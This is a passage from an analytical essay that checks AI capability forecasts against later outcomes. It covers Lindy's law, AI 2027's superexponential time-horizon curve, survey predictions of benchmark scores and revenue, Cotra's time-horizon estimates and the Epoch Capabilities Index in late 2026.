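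In February 2026, the rule gave a trend that began in 2019 about a 90% chance of lasting until November. The trend did last, but one success at those odds barely tests the rule. The probability also depends on when the trend started. If it started with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the rule gave a 59% chance in February 2026 that it would end within the next two years, compared with Alexander's 22%.

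Lindy's law also doesn't predict how a trend will change. METR's seven-month doubling, for example, ended because growth sped up. The law's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is doubtful too, because people are more likely to analyse a trend when it has just done something striking.

Ge and colleagues defend their work as an alternative rather than a forecast. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that determining whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field. In the abstract of the later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, they repeat that their goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

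This is a fair defence of the two-component model, whose conclusion explicitly assumes no further breakthrough. They were also right that METR's trend was fragile, though it failed in the opposite direction from the one they expected. The defence is weaker for their claims that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons" and that the inflection point has already passed, because both describe what was happening at the time. Later measurements contradict the second claim.

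### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite bet. In one of the curves behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the total time for all of them is

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D

With D = 4, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. It reaches a working month after 22 months if it starts at one hour, and after 35 months if it starts at one second. Starting 3,600 times lower delays the milestone by only 13 months, compared with almost four years under an exponential with four-month doublings. The blogger titotal criticised the curve in June 2025, partly because the starting point has so little influence.

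The best argument for such a curve is that long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that few tasks inherently take a year, whereas fixing one bug may inherently take an hour. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks and pass the results on to each other, they might be able to complete projects of any size. The time horizon would then rise without limit even if ability improved at a steady rate. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

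Early results were well below AI 2027's curve. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader noted that the curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1.2 hours in February 2026, according to METR's original fit. Another reader pointed out that AI 2027's forecast required a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

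Other expectations of very fast progress in 2025 were also too high. ryan_greenblatt had found some arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 reasonably convincing (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours on the tasks METR used at the time, and models did not reach eight hours until six months later.

How accurate AI 2027 looked by late 2026 depended on the measure. Naam finds that the 80% horizons in AI 2027 are more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal work. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote AI 2027, conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up AI research sooner than in the scenario. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that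 AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that is five months ahead of the scenario.

In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the same group's model gave a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The new estimate is uncertain, however, since METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Newsroom America describes the published version of METR's study as heavily redacted.

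Lifland and colleagues have since extended several trends to predict when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers, though nobody can score these forecasts yet. A linear trend in "research taste", roughly the quality of a researcher's judgement about what to try, gives mid-to-late 2027. An exponential trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

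### Forecasts by people

Many forecasters combine a trend with their own judgement. In a survey at the start of 2025 by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the median predictions with the results. The last two columns convert the gains to logits because scores cannot exceed 100%.

| Benchmark | Score at start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain, logits | Actual gain, logits |
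|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but the actual gain in logits was half the predicted gain. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for this benchmark was also too high. Some participants argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. But a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is steepest at 50%, so a score of 72% is already past that point.

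Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions contain errors, and models have collectively solved 87% of the problems. On Cybench, the participants' forecasts were too low. Some participants expected low scores because the tasks were hard, and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that suggested dangerous hacking skills.

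Participants also badly underestimated revenue, a measure with no maximum. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. As with METR's long-run trend, an exponential was a reasonable choice of curve, but the growth rate was too low.

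The rate was also hard to forecast for 2026. In mid-January, Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent growth looked faster, so Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. Five weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

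If the best systems are at about 40 hours, the original median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the revised guess is so far too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The year is not over, and METR's newer tasks differ somewhat from the ones Cotra had in mind. Still, the revision may have been too large a response to one measurement, especially since that measurement's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

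A forecast for tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning went wrong even faster. It used data up to April 2026 and predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put GPT-6 Astra’s horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 figure.

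### The ECI in late 2026

The straight-line extrapolation of the ECI was only 1.8 points too low in June 2026. At 14 points a year, it would have reached about 166 by early November. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and that this was above the earlier trend.

The line was about 8 points too low, although record-setting models typically fall only 1.2 points from it. At five points per doubling, an 8-point error is a factor of three in the time horizon. The straight line was still more accurate than a forecast of no change from June's record of 162.5, which would have been 11.5 points too low. Any curve that flattened after June would also have done worse than the line.

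OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record, so the jump was not limited to one developer. The jump could be the start of a second acceleration, but two models released within weeks of each other are not enough to establish a new rate. The index's new statistical model may also account for some of the jump.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A forecast of the ECI can therefore be accurate, or even too low, without showing when AI will be able to do a particular job.
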